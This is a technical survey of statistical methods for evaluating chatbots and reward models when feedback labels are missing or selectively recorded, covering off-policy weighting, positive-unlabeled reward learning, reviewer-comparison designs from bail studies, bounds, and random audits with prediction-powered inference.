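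*Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) gave an early formulation of the problem for language models. It uses logged lists of responses that people ranked to estimate how well another model would match people's preferences, without a new human study.

A later and much larger test shows how poorly the weights can work. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) had five systems answer the same 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The old model was Llama 3.3 70B. The others were the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a model told to be unhelpful. GPT-5 scored every answer, and its scores served as the truth. The cheaper GPT-4.1 nano was the everyday judge, and the team calibrated its scores against GPT-5's on a small sample of the answers.

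| Method | Pairs of systems ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Self-normalized weights | 38% |
| Smoothed weights | 47% |
| Doubly robust, smoothed weights | 94.1% |
| New answers scored by the calibrated judge | 94.4% |

Guessing would get 50 percent. For the three systems that really differed from the old model, the effective sample size was between 0.4 and 0.7 percent of the nearly 5,000 answers, equivalent to 20 to 35 answers.

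The copy with a different seed should have had weights of exactly 1 and an effective sample size of 100 percent, but Landesberg and Narayan measured 26 percent. They suspect differences in how the software splits text into tokens, or random variation in the service that reports the probabilities. The probability that a model would write a given answer is known in principle, but a company that uses the model through another firm's interface may get only a noisy version of it.

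Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample to between 82 and 99 percent but did not make the rankings useful. One reason is that when all the weights are close to 1, the weighted average is close to the old model's average, whichever new model the engineer is evaluating.

Landesberg and Narayan attribute the failure mainly to poor coverage. Only 19 to 49 percent of the old answers fell in the region where the changed systems typically write, and they derive a lower bound on the standard error that grows as this share shrinks. Judging by their formula, though, coverage seems to be the smaller part of the problem. A share of 19 percent would roughly double the standard error, but they calculate that it grows by a factor of 24 in total for the system with that share. The rest comes from how unevenly the two models spread their probability within the region.

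The team can avoid these problems by running the new model on old prompts, which usually takes little compute. But it then needs a judge for the new answers, and one calibrated on the old model may misjudge them. The calibrated judge overrated the unhelpful system by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The doubly robust method did about as well as the new answers alone because it also uses them. The weighted correction from the log added only noise. GPT-5's scores served as the ground truth, so these results measure agreement with GPT-5. Because GPT-5 scored every answer, the results provide no evidence about users who choose what to rate.

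*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) uses real human votes and replaces the probability ratios with similarity of meaning. The method represents each answer's content as a list of numbers, then weights the old, human-labeled answers to minimize their total distance from the new model's answers. Finally, it averages an AI judge's scores on the new answers and adds the weighted average of the judge's errors on the old ones. This estimate has the same form as the doubly robust estimator.

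The table shows by how many percentage points each method's estimated win rate differed from the true one on Chatbot Arena. The judge was a combination of small language models. The team had no access to token probabilities, so it used a classifier to estimate the ratios for the first two methods.

| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio weights only | 41.4 | 27.2 |
| Doubly robust, ratio weights | 8.8 | 6.5 |
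| Judge plus unweighted correction | 8.6 | 7.5 |
| Judge plus OTROPE's correction | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 as judge, no correction | 15.3 | 22.8 |

Ratio weights alone were the worst method in the table, but their error barely changed between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points for GPT-4. Nearly all the weights were probably close to zero, so the estimate was too low every time. An engineer who judged reliability by how much repeated estimates varied would have wrongly trusted this method.

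OTROPE requires that the old answers cover the same range of meanings as the new ones, and that answers with similar meanings draw similar errors from the judge. The second condition could fail for a fluent answer with one wrong number, which is close in meaning to the correct version. When the team used simple word counts to represent the answers, OTROPE was still the best or tied for best in three of four comparisons.

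The ratios get even worse when agents take many steps, such as browsing and running code. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) avoids them by training a simulator of the environment on logged runs and running the new agent in it. The estimate then depends on how accurately the simulator responds to actions that the old agents rarely took.

### Learning from copies alone

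Many logs show when a user liked an answer, for example by copying it into a document, but contain no record of dissatisfaction, not even a thumbs down. Computer scientists call learning from such logs positive-unlabeled learning, because the data contain positive examples and unlabeled ones, which are a mix of positives and negatives.

The basic method recovers the missing negatives by subtraction. If π is the share of all answers that satisfy users, then

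loss on dissatisfied users' answers = loss on all answers − π × loss on satisfied users' answers

where every loss treats the answers as negatives, and the first is weighted by how common such answers are. The engineer can compute the middle term from the whole log and estimate the last from the copied answers. This requires knowing π and assuming that copied answers are typical of all satisfying ones. With a flexible model, the difference can also come out below zero, which no real loss can do, so a popular variant called NNPU stops it from going negative.

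The answers users copy are often not typical. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, gives the example of users who copy a good factual answer but rarely copy good advice about stress. Researchers at the social media company Xiaohongshu and several universities developed its method, ImplicitRM, which tries to learn simultaneously which users are satisfied and which are inclined to act.

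The method assumes that a user copies an answer only if satisfied and inclined to act, so Y = Y* × S. Here S is also hidden, because a dissatisfied user who would have acted leaves the same blank as everyone else. There are four groups:

| Group | Satisfied (Y*) | Inclined to act (S) | Copied (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-active | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Negative-active | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Positive-passive | 1 | 0 | 0 |
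| Negative-passive | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A frozen language model turns each prompt and answer into numbers. Two small networks read these numbers. One estimates p, the probability that the user is satisfied, and the other estimates s, the probability that the user is inclined to act. Training repeats four steps:

1. Compute p and s for a batch of answers.
2. Put every copied answer in the positive-active group. Divide every other answer among the remaining groups in proportion to (1 − p)s, p(1 − s) and (1 − p)(1 − s).
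3. Treat these group probabilities as fixed for the moment, so that the networks cannot lower their loss by changing the targets.
4. Move p towards the total probability of the two positive groups, and s towards the total for the two active groups.

Suppose p is 0.6 and s is 0.3 for an answer that nobody copied. The three products are 0.12, 0.42 and 0.28, which add up to 0.82. The positive-passive group's share is 0.42/0.82, or 51 percent, so the answer enters training as 51 percent satisfying. The naive method would count it as zero. After training, the team keeps the satisfaction network as the reward model.

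### What ImplicitRM achieved

The team tested the method on three datasets in which every answer has a label. They split the labels at the median into satisfied and dissatisfied, hid most of the information to imitate a log of copies, and tested each model on the true labels. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true labels that a model explains.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
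|---|---|---|---|
| Naive (uncopied counts as zero) | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Doubly robust | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| NNPU | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| SelectMix (a method for noisy labels) | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Plain weighting did poorly because it still counted uncopied answers as negatives, and weights cannot correct wrong labels. ImplicitRM had the highest R² throughout, although SelectMix had a smaller average absolute error on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback.

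The team then used reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF to train two chatbots, and DeepSeek-V3.2 judged whether the chatbots' replies to harmful prompts were safe. The table gives the safety scores for the larger chatbot, Qwen2.5 7B, as percentages.

| Reward model | HarmBench | StrongReject | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 83.8 | 90.1 | 76.5 |
| SelectMix | 90.3 | 94.4 | 84.1 |
| ImplicitRM | 92.6 | 97.1 | 88.3 |

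The smaller chatbot, Qwen3 4B, improved by 6 to 9 points over the naive version. But the judge's instructions count every refusal as safe, so a chatbot that refused everything would score 100. The paper reports no matching test on harmless requests, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better judgment and how much from refusing more.

### Which network has learned satisfaction?

The paper proves that ImplicitRM's loss for the satisfaction network is an unbiased estimate of the loss on the true labels, if the group probabilities are correct. The method calculates those probabilities from its own p and s, so they are correct only if the networks already estimate accurately how likely users are to be satisfied and to act, which is what training is supposed to achieve.

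The log records only how often users copy each kind of answer, and under the model that rate is p × s. Swapping p and s doesn't change the product. In the four steps, the swap exchanges the negative-active and positive-passive groups, as well as the two networks' losses. The total loss and the fit to the log stay the same, but the network the team keeps as its reward model now predicts who is inclined to act.

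Many other pairs fit equally well, for the same reason that a log of thumbs ratings does not determine the satisfaction rate. In the farewell example, all three rows of this table predict 9 positive reactions per 10,000 reference answers and 60 per 10,000 farewells.

| | Reference answer: p | Reference answer: s | Farewell: p | Farewell: s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 90% | 0.1% | 60% | 1% |
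| Exchanged | 0.1% | 90% | 1% | 60% |
| Same inclination to act for both | 9% | 1% | 60% | 1% |

Only the first row ranks the reference answer higher.

The training loop does not favor the true row either. Suppose users copy the answer with p at 0.6 and s at 0.3 18 percent of the time. The target for p is 1 in the 18 percent of cases where they copy it and 0.42/0.82 in the other 82 percent. The average target is 0.18 + 0.42 = 0.60, so training leaves p unchanged. If the values of p and s are exchanged, the average target for p is 0.18 + 0.12 = 0.30, and training again changes nothing. In general, when p × s matches the copy rate in the log, the average target for p is p × s + p × (1 − s) = p, so training stays at whichever pair of values it has reached.

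Nothing in the appendix would make one network learn satisfaction and the other the inclination to act. Both networks take the same numbers from the same frozen model, have the same layers, and train at the same rate. The proof assumes that satisfaction and the inclination to act are independent given the answer, which is also symmetric. The frozen model is a reward model, so quality is easy to read from its output, but this is true for both networks. If the team used true labels to pick settings or stopping times, that choice could favor runs where the satisfaction network learned satisfaction. An earlier version of the paper, *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Preference*, mentions tuning on a validation set without specifying which labels it used.

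If the two networks started with identical outputs, they would get identical targets, and both would converge to the square root of the copying rate. In practice, they start from different random values, so chance influences which pair of outputs they reach. The square root ranks answers in the same order as the copying rate, so a reward model of this kind would still prefer the farewell.

### Does the simulation contain the problem?

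ImplicitRM gets good results despite the many possible solutions because of how its users are simulated. In the simulation, which *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Preference* describes most clearly, a satisfied user always acts and a dissatisfied user acts half the time. The team then hides positive labels at random until only a chosen share α of the satisfied users' answers still appears as copied.

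This does not match the proof's independence assumption, because satisfaction directly affects who acts. The mismatch is harmless. The log does not record dissatisfied users' actions, so it would look the same however often they acted. For the satisfaction network, s needs to be right only for satisfied users.

A more serious problem is that the simulation gives every answer that satisfied the user the same chance α of appearing as copied. It leaves out the difference between factual answers, which people copy, and advice, which they don't. The simulation therefore meets the standard assumption of positive-unlabeled learning, that the visible positives are typical of all positives, but the paper proposes a new method because real logs violate that assumption.

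With a constant α, the copying rate is α times the satisfaction rate, so given enough data, even the naive model would rank the answers correctly. But its predictions would all be too low, which lowers R². Suppose half of all answers satisfy users and a correct model has an R² of 0.52, as ImplicitRM does on UltraFeedback. Halving all its predictions would lower R² to 0.14 without changing the order of any two answers. The naive model's actual R² on UltraFeedback is 0.15. The match may be a coincidence, since the paper does not give the α behind its main results, and on the other two datasets the naive model did better than this calculation predicts. Still, the calculation shows that a large gap in R² need not mean that one model ranks answers better.

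Taking a square root also raises predictions that are too low, for example from 0.5 to 0.71. So two networks that had learned nearly the same thing could beat the naive model on R² in this simulation without having separated satisfaction from the inclination to act.

The team also froze the network for s and saw R² on PKU-SafeRLHF fall from 0.79 to 0.65. They conclude that the inclination to act differs between answers. In the simulation as described, this inclination is the same for all satisfied users, so R² more likely fell because the frozen network's values were wrong for everyone.

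A fairer test would make satisfied simulated users copy some kinds of answer ten times as often as others and measure whether the reward model correctly ranks answers of different kinds against each other. The downstream safety results cannot replace this test, because those reward models learned from the same simulated users.

### Giving the networks different information

An engineer can break the tie with something that affects copying but not satisfaction. Suppose copying is easy on a laptop and awkward on a phone, and users like the same answers on both:

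| | Satisfied users | Copied on laptops | Copied on phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 90% | 9% | 1.8% |
| Answer B | 60% | 6% | 1.2% |

If the satisfaction network takes only the answer as input and the other network takes only the device, they can no longer exchange roles. The log then shows that A satisfies 1.5 times as many users as B, and that satisfied laptop users copy five times as readily as satisfied phone users. It still does not show the overall level of satisfaction, since satisfaction rates of 45 and 30 percent would fit if users copied twice as readily.

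The ranking depends on keeping the answer out of the second network. If A is a block of code and B is advice about stress, users may copy A more often on every device just because people paste code. The satisfaction network would then count that habit as quality, and the device data would not reveal the mistake.

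## Comparing reviewers and bounding what was never seen

Weights and imputed labels give the right answer only if the engineer has a correct model of which labels are missing or what they would have been. Other methods need weaker assumptions. Some compare reviewers whose decisions reveal many outcomes with reviewers whose decisions reveal few. Others give a range of answers that covers every value the missing labels could take.

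Suppose a company's chatbot drafts replies to customers, and a human reviewer releases or blocks each draft. A released reply fails if the customer writes again about the same problem within a week, which the company can see in its records. Nobody finds out whether a blocked draft would have failed. The company wants to know whether a risk score, such as one based on its reward model, could choose which drafts to release better than the reviewers do.

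### Contraction

*The Selective Labels Problem* introduced contraction, which needs reviewers who differ in strictness and receive drafts at random. Suppose two reviewers get 1,000 drafts each. The lenient reviewer releases 90 percent of them and the stricter one 60 percent. The company then takes four steps:

1. Use the model to score the 900 replies that the lenient reviewer released.
2. Drop the riskiest 300, which leaves 600, or 60 percent of the original 1,000.
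3. Count the failures among those 600. The company knows all of them, because customers received all 600 replies.
4. Compare this number with the failures among the stricter reviewer's 600 replies.

| | Released | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient reviewer | 900 | 90 |
| Stricter reviewer | 600 | 45 |
| Lenient reviewer, after the model drops 300 | 600 | 35 |

Because the company assigned the drafts at random, both reviewers received about the same mix. The stricter reviewer released 300 fewer replies and had 45 fewer failures. The model also removed 300 replies but avoided 55 failures, so it was better at finding the ones that would fail.

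The comparison is invalid if the stricter reviewer gets the more difficult customers. It also needs many drafts. With 1,000 per reviewer, the difference of 10 failures has a standard error of about 9, so it could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 each, the difference would be 100 and the standard error about 28. The model must not have trained on the replies it is ranking. The company also cannot use contraction to test a release rate above 90 percent, because it has no outcomes for the drafts that even the lenient reviewer blocked.

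Because of those 100 blocked drafts, the 35 failures reflect the lenient reviewer and the model together. If the model had picked 600 of the 1,000 drafts by itself, it might have included 20 that the reviewer blocked. Contraction replaces these with the next 20 released drafts in the ranking. If 2 of the replacements failed, the model alone would have had 33 known failures and between 0 and 20 unknown ones, for a total of 33 to 53. It could therefore have done better or worse than the stricter reviewer, who had 45.

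### Bail judges in New York

The best-known application is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), a study of bail decisions. Their 2017 working paper with the same title gives many of the details. The team had records of 758,027 defendants whom judges in New York City either released or jailed before trial. Judges there may consider only whether a defendant will miss a court date, so the algorithm predicted missed court dates.

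In New York, which judge hears a case depends largely on who is working that day, though assignment is not formally random. The team therefore compared judges who sat in the same courthouse on the same weekday of the same month. Within these groups, defendants' recorded characteristics did not vary systematically with the judge's leniency. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9 percent of defendants. The team started with the defendants those judges released, used the algorithm to choose which of them to jail as well, and compared the results with those of the stricter judges.

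| Compared with the most lenient fifth | Second most lenient fifth | Average of the four stricter fifths |
|---|---|---|
| Extra defendants jailed by judges (percentage points) | 6.6 | 13.0 |
| Fall in missed court dates | 9.9% | 18.7% |
| Fall if the algorithm had picked as many defendants | 20.1% | 32.9% |
| Extra jailing the algorithm needed to match the judges (percentage points) | 2.8 | 6.3 |

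Stricter judges jailed people from across the whole range of predicted risk. The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed more people than the most lenient fifth. They could have found all these extra detainees among the riskiest 12 percent of defendants, but only a third came from that group.

As in the company's example, these gains come from lenient judges and the algorithm together. Lenient judges might have been unusually good at spotting bad risks that don't appear in the records. If so, the people they released should have behaved better than people with the same predicted risk whom stricter judges released. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model only on defendants released by lenient judges and found that its predictions also fitted those released by stricter judges. This is reassuring, though the predictions could also fit if the lenient judges were more skilled and this happened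 to offset the stricter judges' greater selectivity. They also compared sessions in which the same judge released more or fewer people than usual, and again found no sign that judges made good use of unrecorded information.

The study's headline figures are for a larger change, in which the algorithm would make every decision. Kleinberg and colleagues estimate that it could reduce crime (here, missed court dates) by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or reduce the jailing rate by up to 41.9 percent without more crime. Contraction cannot produce these figures, because the algorithm would release some people whom judges jailed. The team estimated those people's outcomes from released defendants with similar records.

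They then tested how much the result depended on this step. At each level of predicted risk, they kept the estimated outcomes only for a share of defendants equal to the share the most lenient judges released, and assumed that everyone else would miss court if released. The reduction in crime fell to about 14 percent, which is 58 percent of its earlier size, and the reduction in jailing fell to about 19 percent, which is 44 percent of its earlier size. Much of the gain survived because most of it came from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released, and the court knew what those people did after release.

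### Ranges instead of estimates

The company could also evaluate a model without assuming anything about the drafts that reviewers blocked. Suppose the model would release 700 of 1,000 drafts. Reviewers released 600 of those 700, and 30 of the replies failed. Anywhere from none to all of the other 100 would have failed, so the model's total is between 30 and 130 failures, a rate of 4.3 to 18.6 percent. The 300 drafts that the model would block do not affect this rate.

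Economists call this partial identification, and much of the theory goes back to Charles Manski's work around 1990. The range comes from what the company never observed, so more of the same data would reduce only the sampling error at both ends.

Whether such a range is useful depends on the decision. The company can adopt the model if it can tolerate a failure rate of 20 percent, and should reject the model if it can tolerate only 3 percent. If its limit is 10 percent, it needs better data or another assumption.

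One such assumption, used in the method of De-Arteaga and colleagues, is that reviewers are right when they nearly all agree. If 80 of the 100 blocked drafts are of a kind that almost every reviewer blocks, the company could count those 80 as failures. This would narrow the range to between 110 and 130, but the range would be wrong if the reviewers shared a prejudice.

The width of the range depends on how many drafts the model would release but the reviewers blocked. The range is narrow when reviewers release nearly everything, but wide with voluntary ratings, which leave almost everything unlabeled. In the original chatbot example, users rated only 3.6 percent of answers, so the satisfaction rate could be anywhere from 1.6 to 98 percent.

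### What a randomized trial adds

Many organizations want a model to advise their reviewers before they let it act alone. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) studies trials that randomize whether a human decision-maker sees a model's recommendation. The human always makes the final decision.

They count two kinds of mistake. For the company, these are releasing a draft that fails, which it sees, and blocking one that would have been fine, which it doesn't see. The table shows invented results for 1,000 drafts in each arm of such a trial. The model can score every draft, including those in the arm where reviewers never see its advice.

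| Model's recommendation | Reviewer's decision and outcome | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Released, failed | 30 | 50 |
| Release | Released, fine | 570 | 565 |
| Release | Blocked | 100 | 85 |
| Block | Released, failed | 50 | 10 |
| Block | Released, fine | 150 | 150 |
| Block | Blocked | 100 | 140 |

Without advice, reviewers released 80 replies that failed and 720 that were fine. With advice, they released 60 that failed and 715 that were fine. Random assignment makes the unknown number of good drafts, G, equal on average in the two arms. Reviewers blocked G − 720 good drafts without advice and G − 715 with it, so advice led them to block 5 more. This difference doesn't depend on G, but the company still doesn't know how many good drafts either group blocked.

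Advice therefore prevented 20 failures but led to 5 more good drafts being blocked, for 15 fewer mistakes overall. It was worth having unless blocking a good draft is more than four times as bad as releasing one that fails. D'Amour points out that this comparison needs only each arm's release rate and failure rate, which people who use contraction already calculate. Unlike contraction, the comparison requires the company to state how bad it considers each kind of mistake.

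The result requires that advice affect customers only through the reviewer's decision. A label such as "checked by AI" on the reply would violate this condition if it changed how customers responded. Advice on one draft must also not affect decisions on later drafts, but it could if reviewers learn from the model and apply what they learned when they have no advice.

The trial has no arm in which the model acts alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues can only give bounds for that case. In the arm without advice, the model would block 200 drafts that reviewers released. Of these, 50 failed and 150 were fine, so the model would make 100 more mistakes than the reviewers on this group. It would also release 100 drafts that reviewers blocked. If all of these were good, the model would make 100 fewer mistakes than the reviewers on them, and if all were bad, it would make 100 more. In total, the model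 would make between 0 and 200 more mistakes than reviewers without advice.

The other arm narrows this range. Reviewers with advice released 50 failing replies among the drafts that the model would release, so each arm contains at least 50 such failures. Reviewers without advice had found only 30, so at least 20 of the 100 drafts they blocked must have been bad and at most 80 were good. The model would therefore make between 40 and 200 more mistakes than the reviewers. With the second arm, the company learns that the reviewers are better than the model.

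D'Amour explains why the company cannot narrow the range further by combining everything that either arm released. Nobody can send the same draft through both arms, so nobody knows how much their decisions overlap. The 565 good replies in one arm may be much the same kinds of draft as the 570 in the other. The best the company can do is take the larger count of known failures and the larger count of known successes, each from whichever arm has it. This can give a tighter range than the more lenient arm does alone. Ben-Michael and colleagues also calculate the bounds within groups of similar cases and then average them, which can tighten them again.

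### The trial in Dane County

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this to a trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Dane County, Wisconsin. The PSA is a risk score based on a defendant's age and criminal history. A fixed formula turns the score into a recommendation for cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without paying a deposit. The team analyzed 1,891 first arrests, about 40 percent of the cases in the trial, so the results are provisional.

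Judges' decisions matched the recommendation in 76 percent of cases when they saw it and 70 percent when they did not. Seeing it did not make their decisions significantly more accurate, whether the team counted missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes.

On its own, the PSA would have recommended more unnecessary cash bail than the judges imposed. The team could conclude this from the counts, despite the missing outcomes. Among the 943 cases without advice, the PSA recommended cash bail for 195 people to whom the judge gave a signature bond, and a signature bond for only 89 people on whom the judge imposed cash bail. Even if cash bail was unnecessary for all 89, the PSA would still have recommended more unnecessary cash bail as long as more than 89 of the 195 committed no misconduct. That is probably true, since the three kinds of misconduct occurred in only 5 to 25 percent of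 all cases.

For violent crime, the PSA also made significantly more mistakes overall. The paper's introduction makes the same claim about missed court dates, but its detailed results favor judges on that outcome only if an unnecessary cash bail counts at least 1.63 times as much as a wrongly granted signature bond. If the two errors count equally, the comparison is inconclusive.

The same data can test a model that did not exist when the trial began, as long as the model can score the old cases. The team gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open-weight language model, and asked it to choose between the two kinds of bail. Llama 3 also recommended far more unnecessary cash bail than the judges imposed. This result covers one older model and one prompt, and a newer model might do better.

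The trial and the New York study seem to disagree about whether algorithms beat judges because they tested different things. Kleinberg and colleagues trained their algorithm on local data and compared it with judges at the same release rate. In the trial, the PSA's formula recommended cash bail in 36 percent of the cases where judges received no advice, while the judges imposed it in 25 percent. A score that ranks people well can still do badly if the threshold is too strict. The New York figures also depend on judges following the algorithm every time, and judges in Dane County did not always follow the PSA.

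### What further assumptions buy

Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, treat the assignment of reviewers as an instrumental variable. This requires that reviewers differ in how often they release similar drafts, that the assignment be unrelated to hidden features of the drafts, and that it affect a draft's label only by determining whether the label is recorded.

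These conditions alone generally give a range. In the contraction example, the lenient reviewer's 1,000 drafts contained 90 known failures and 100 blocked drafts, so between 90 and 190 would have failed if released. To get a single number, the company can divide the difference in failures between the two reviewers by the difference in releases:

(90 − 45) / (900 − 600) = 15 percent

This estimate implies that 150 of the 1,000 drafts would fail. It is right if, among drafts with the same recorded features, the gap between the two reviewers' release rates is unrelated to how likely a draft is to fail. This would be true if the lenient reviewer were 30 percentage points more likely to release every draft, good or bad. But a stricter reviewer probably blocks mainly the doubtful drafts, while both release the clearly good ones. The 15 percent is then the failure rate for the doubtful drafts, and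 the rate for all drafts could be higher or lower.

Chen and colleagues consider the condition too strong for many applications, so they also derive the tightest possible bounds without it. They then train classifiers to do well in the worst case within those bounds. This goes further than contraction, which evaluates an existing model.

Outside knowledge can also narrow the possibilities. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, studied breast cancer in 54,746 younger British women. Over ten years, 51 percent of the women had a mammogram, and doctors diagnosed cancer in about 3 percent of those tested. The team assumed from national statistics that 2 percent of all the women would develop it. The rate among untested women then follows from arithmetic:

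(0.02 − 0.51 × 0.03) / 0.49 = about 1 percent

To find out which untested women were at risk, the team needed a statistical model in which risk depends on recorded and hidden features, and women at higher risk are more likely to be tested. They added a second constraint: some features, such as height, affect testing only through risk. Unlike worst-case bounds, this approach can fail if the model of testing is wrong.

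Without the known cancer rate, the model's estimate of risk rose and then fell with age, which contradicts medical knowledge. Britain invites women for routine screening from the age of 50, so younger women who get a mammogram often have a particular reason to. Adding the known rate removed the false decline. Among untested women who came back for a later visit, 4.1 percent of those in the highest fifth of predicted risk had developed cancer, compared with 1.6 percent in the lowest. This is encouraging, although women who return may differ from those who don't.

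A chatbot team could use a known satisfaction rate in the same way. If the team in the original example learned from another source that 80 percent of users were satisfied, only reaction rates of 2 and 10 percent would fit the log.

In hospitals, chance also affects who gets tested. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that doctors ordered needless tests for heart attacks but also left some predictably high-risk patients untested, and these patients went on to suffer serious harm, including death. Doctors might have had good reasons not to test a frail patient, so the team also compared emergency department shifts that test more patients with shifts that test fewer. If similar patients arrive on both kinds of shift, what doctors knew about individual patients can't easily explain a difference in their later health. The comparison confirmed that doctors tested some patients needlessly and failed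 to test others who needed it.

A company may also need to know whether it could replace its model with a fairer one that is just as accurate. For example, a safety filter might block more messages from speakers of one dialect. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* tests whether any values of the missing labels would make the current model efficient, meaning that no alternative improves fairness or either group's accuracy without worsening another of these measures. If no such values exist, the paper constructs a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing labels are. These results count each wrong decision as an error and measure fairness by how equally the two groups receive each decision. If labels are missing at random and every kind of case has a reasonable chance of a label, the paper's methods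 can estimate the best available trade-offs exactly, provide confidence sets, and handle other measures. The October 2026 draft does not yet apply these methods to real data.

### What a feedback log would need

Companies often discard the information that these methods require, although most of it is cheap to record.

| Method | What must be random | What the log must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bounds | Nothing | Every draft, including blocked ones, with the decision and any outcome |
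| Contraction, or reviewers as an instrument | Which reviewer gets each draft | The same, plus the reviewer's identity |
| Trial of a model's advice | Whether the reviewer sees the advice | The same as for bounds, plus whether the reviewer saw it |

A team that routes difficult drafts to its best reviewers can still assign drafts at random among reviewers with similar expertise. It should then record these groups and compare reviewers only within them. It also needs to keep the full text of blocked drafts, because otherwise it cannot find out which ones a new model would have released.

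In bail, a judge decides whether to release a defendant and the defendant's behavior determines the outcome, but an annotator who decides whether to rate an answer usually also supplies the rating. Suppose one annotator skips few answers and grades generously, and another skips many and grades harshly. Which annotator is assigned then affects the labels directly, which violates the third condition for an instrument. A company can avoid this by having one reviewer decide which transcripts need a closer look and having an expert who does not know which reviewer sent them judge the content.

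None of the studies described here uses these methods to evaluate a reward model, and it is unclear whether anyone else has. The test of Llama 3 comes closest, but there the language model made bail decisions. Meta's experiment with hearts randomly assigned users to versions of its chatbot that wrote different answers. The number of good answers could differ between the groups, so it would not cancel as G does in the company's trial. To use that result, Meta would have to keep the answers the same and randomize something that affects only which answers get a label.

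## Random audits and other labels collected by design

The methods so far start from labels that users, moderators or annotators chose to give. A team can instead randomly select which items people will judge, using propensities it sets itself. It then knows every item's propensity, and whether an item gets a label cannot depend on what the label would be.

Suppose a chatbot produces 100,000 transcripts in a week. Users and automatic checks flag 1,000 of them, and reviewers confirm a problem in 400. The team wants to know the detection rate, the share of all problematic transcripts that get flagged.

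Reviewing the flagged transcripts shows that 40 percent of flags are correct, but not how many of the other 99,000 transcripts contain problems. It could be none or all of them, so however carefully reviewers read the flagged cases, the detection rate could be anywhere from 0.4 to 100 percent.

The team therefore draws 2,000 of the 99,000 unflagged transcripts at random, and reviewers find 4 problems. Each unflagged transcript had a chance of 2,000/99,000 of entering the sample, so each problem counts 49.5 times:

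missed problems ≈ 4 × 49.5 = 198

detection rate ≈ 400 / (400 + 198) = 67 percent

Random audits allow inverse propensity weighting with selection probabilities that are known rather than estimated. A transcript has the same chance of being audited whether the user failed to report a problem out of embarrassment or because they never noticed it.

The estimate is rough because it is based on only four problems. The 95 percent interval runs from 54 to 506 missed problems, which puts the detection rate between 44 and 88 percent. If reviewers read 8,000 transcripts and found 16 problems, the interval for the detection rate would shrink to about 55 to 78 percent.

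Even if random checks found no problems, some could remain. If a share p of transcripts has problems, the probability that n random checks all come back clean is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, so statisticians use 3/n as an upper limit on p with 95 percent confidence. After 2,000 clean checks, the limit is 0.15 percent, or about 149 missed problems.

Reviewers must also judge every transcript the lottery picks. Suppose they skip 20 of the 2,000 because the content is disturbing or too technical. If all 20 had problems, the estimated number of missed problems would rise to 1,188 and the detection rate would fall to 25 percent.

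### Adding a model's labels to a few human ones

Human reviewers are expensive, while a language model can judge every answer cheaply but with some bias. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine the two:

estimate = average model label on unaudited items + average of (human label − model label) on audited items

The second term corrects for the model's average error. The method needs no assumption about how accurate the model is, but the model must not have been trained on the audited labels. Survey statisticians have long called this formula the difference estimator. It is closely related to the doubly robust estimator, with a propensity that is known and equal for all items.

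Suppose a judge model approves 85 percent of 100,000 answers. Experts rate another 500 answers, drawn at random, and approve 395 of them (79 percent), while the judge approves 430 (86 percent). The judge is 7 points too generous on the audited answers, so the estimate is 85 − 7 = 78 percent. Its standard error is

√(variance of (human − model) / n + variance of model labels / N)

where n is the number of audited items and N the number of unaudited ones. If the judge wrongly approves 50 of the 500 answers and wrongly rejects 15, the standard error is 1.6 points. With the experts' ratings alone, it would be 1.8 points. The 100,000 model labels are therefore worth about 160 extra expert ratings. Giving the model's labels a weight of 0.67, which minimizes the variance here, raises this to about 240.

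Another approach is to estimate how often the judge passes bad answers and fails good ones, then use those error rates to correct its approval rate. In the example, this gives 77 percent. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares the two approaches and notes that prediction-powered inference doesn't require estimates of these error rates. In simulations, *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) found that intervals from prediction-powered inference were valid, while those from an earlier correction method were valid only under very strong assumptions.

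The human labels must still come from a random sample. If the team used voluntary thumbs ratings, the correction would measure the judge's error only among users who chose to leave a rating.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculated how much a model judge can reduce the need for human labels. With unlimited model labels, the best method multiplies the effective number of human labels by 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones. They proved that this factor is at most 2 if scores are either right or wrong and the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades. Under those conditions, a team testing a new model that is better than any available judge still needs at least half as many human labels as it would without a judge. In their experiments, the factor exceeded 2 only when the best models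 of the time judged much weaker ones.

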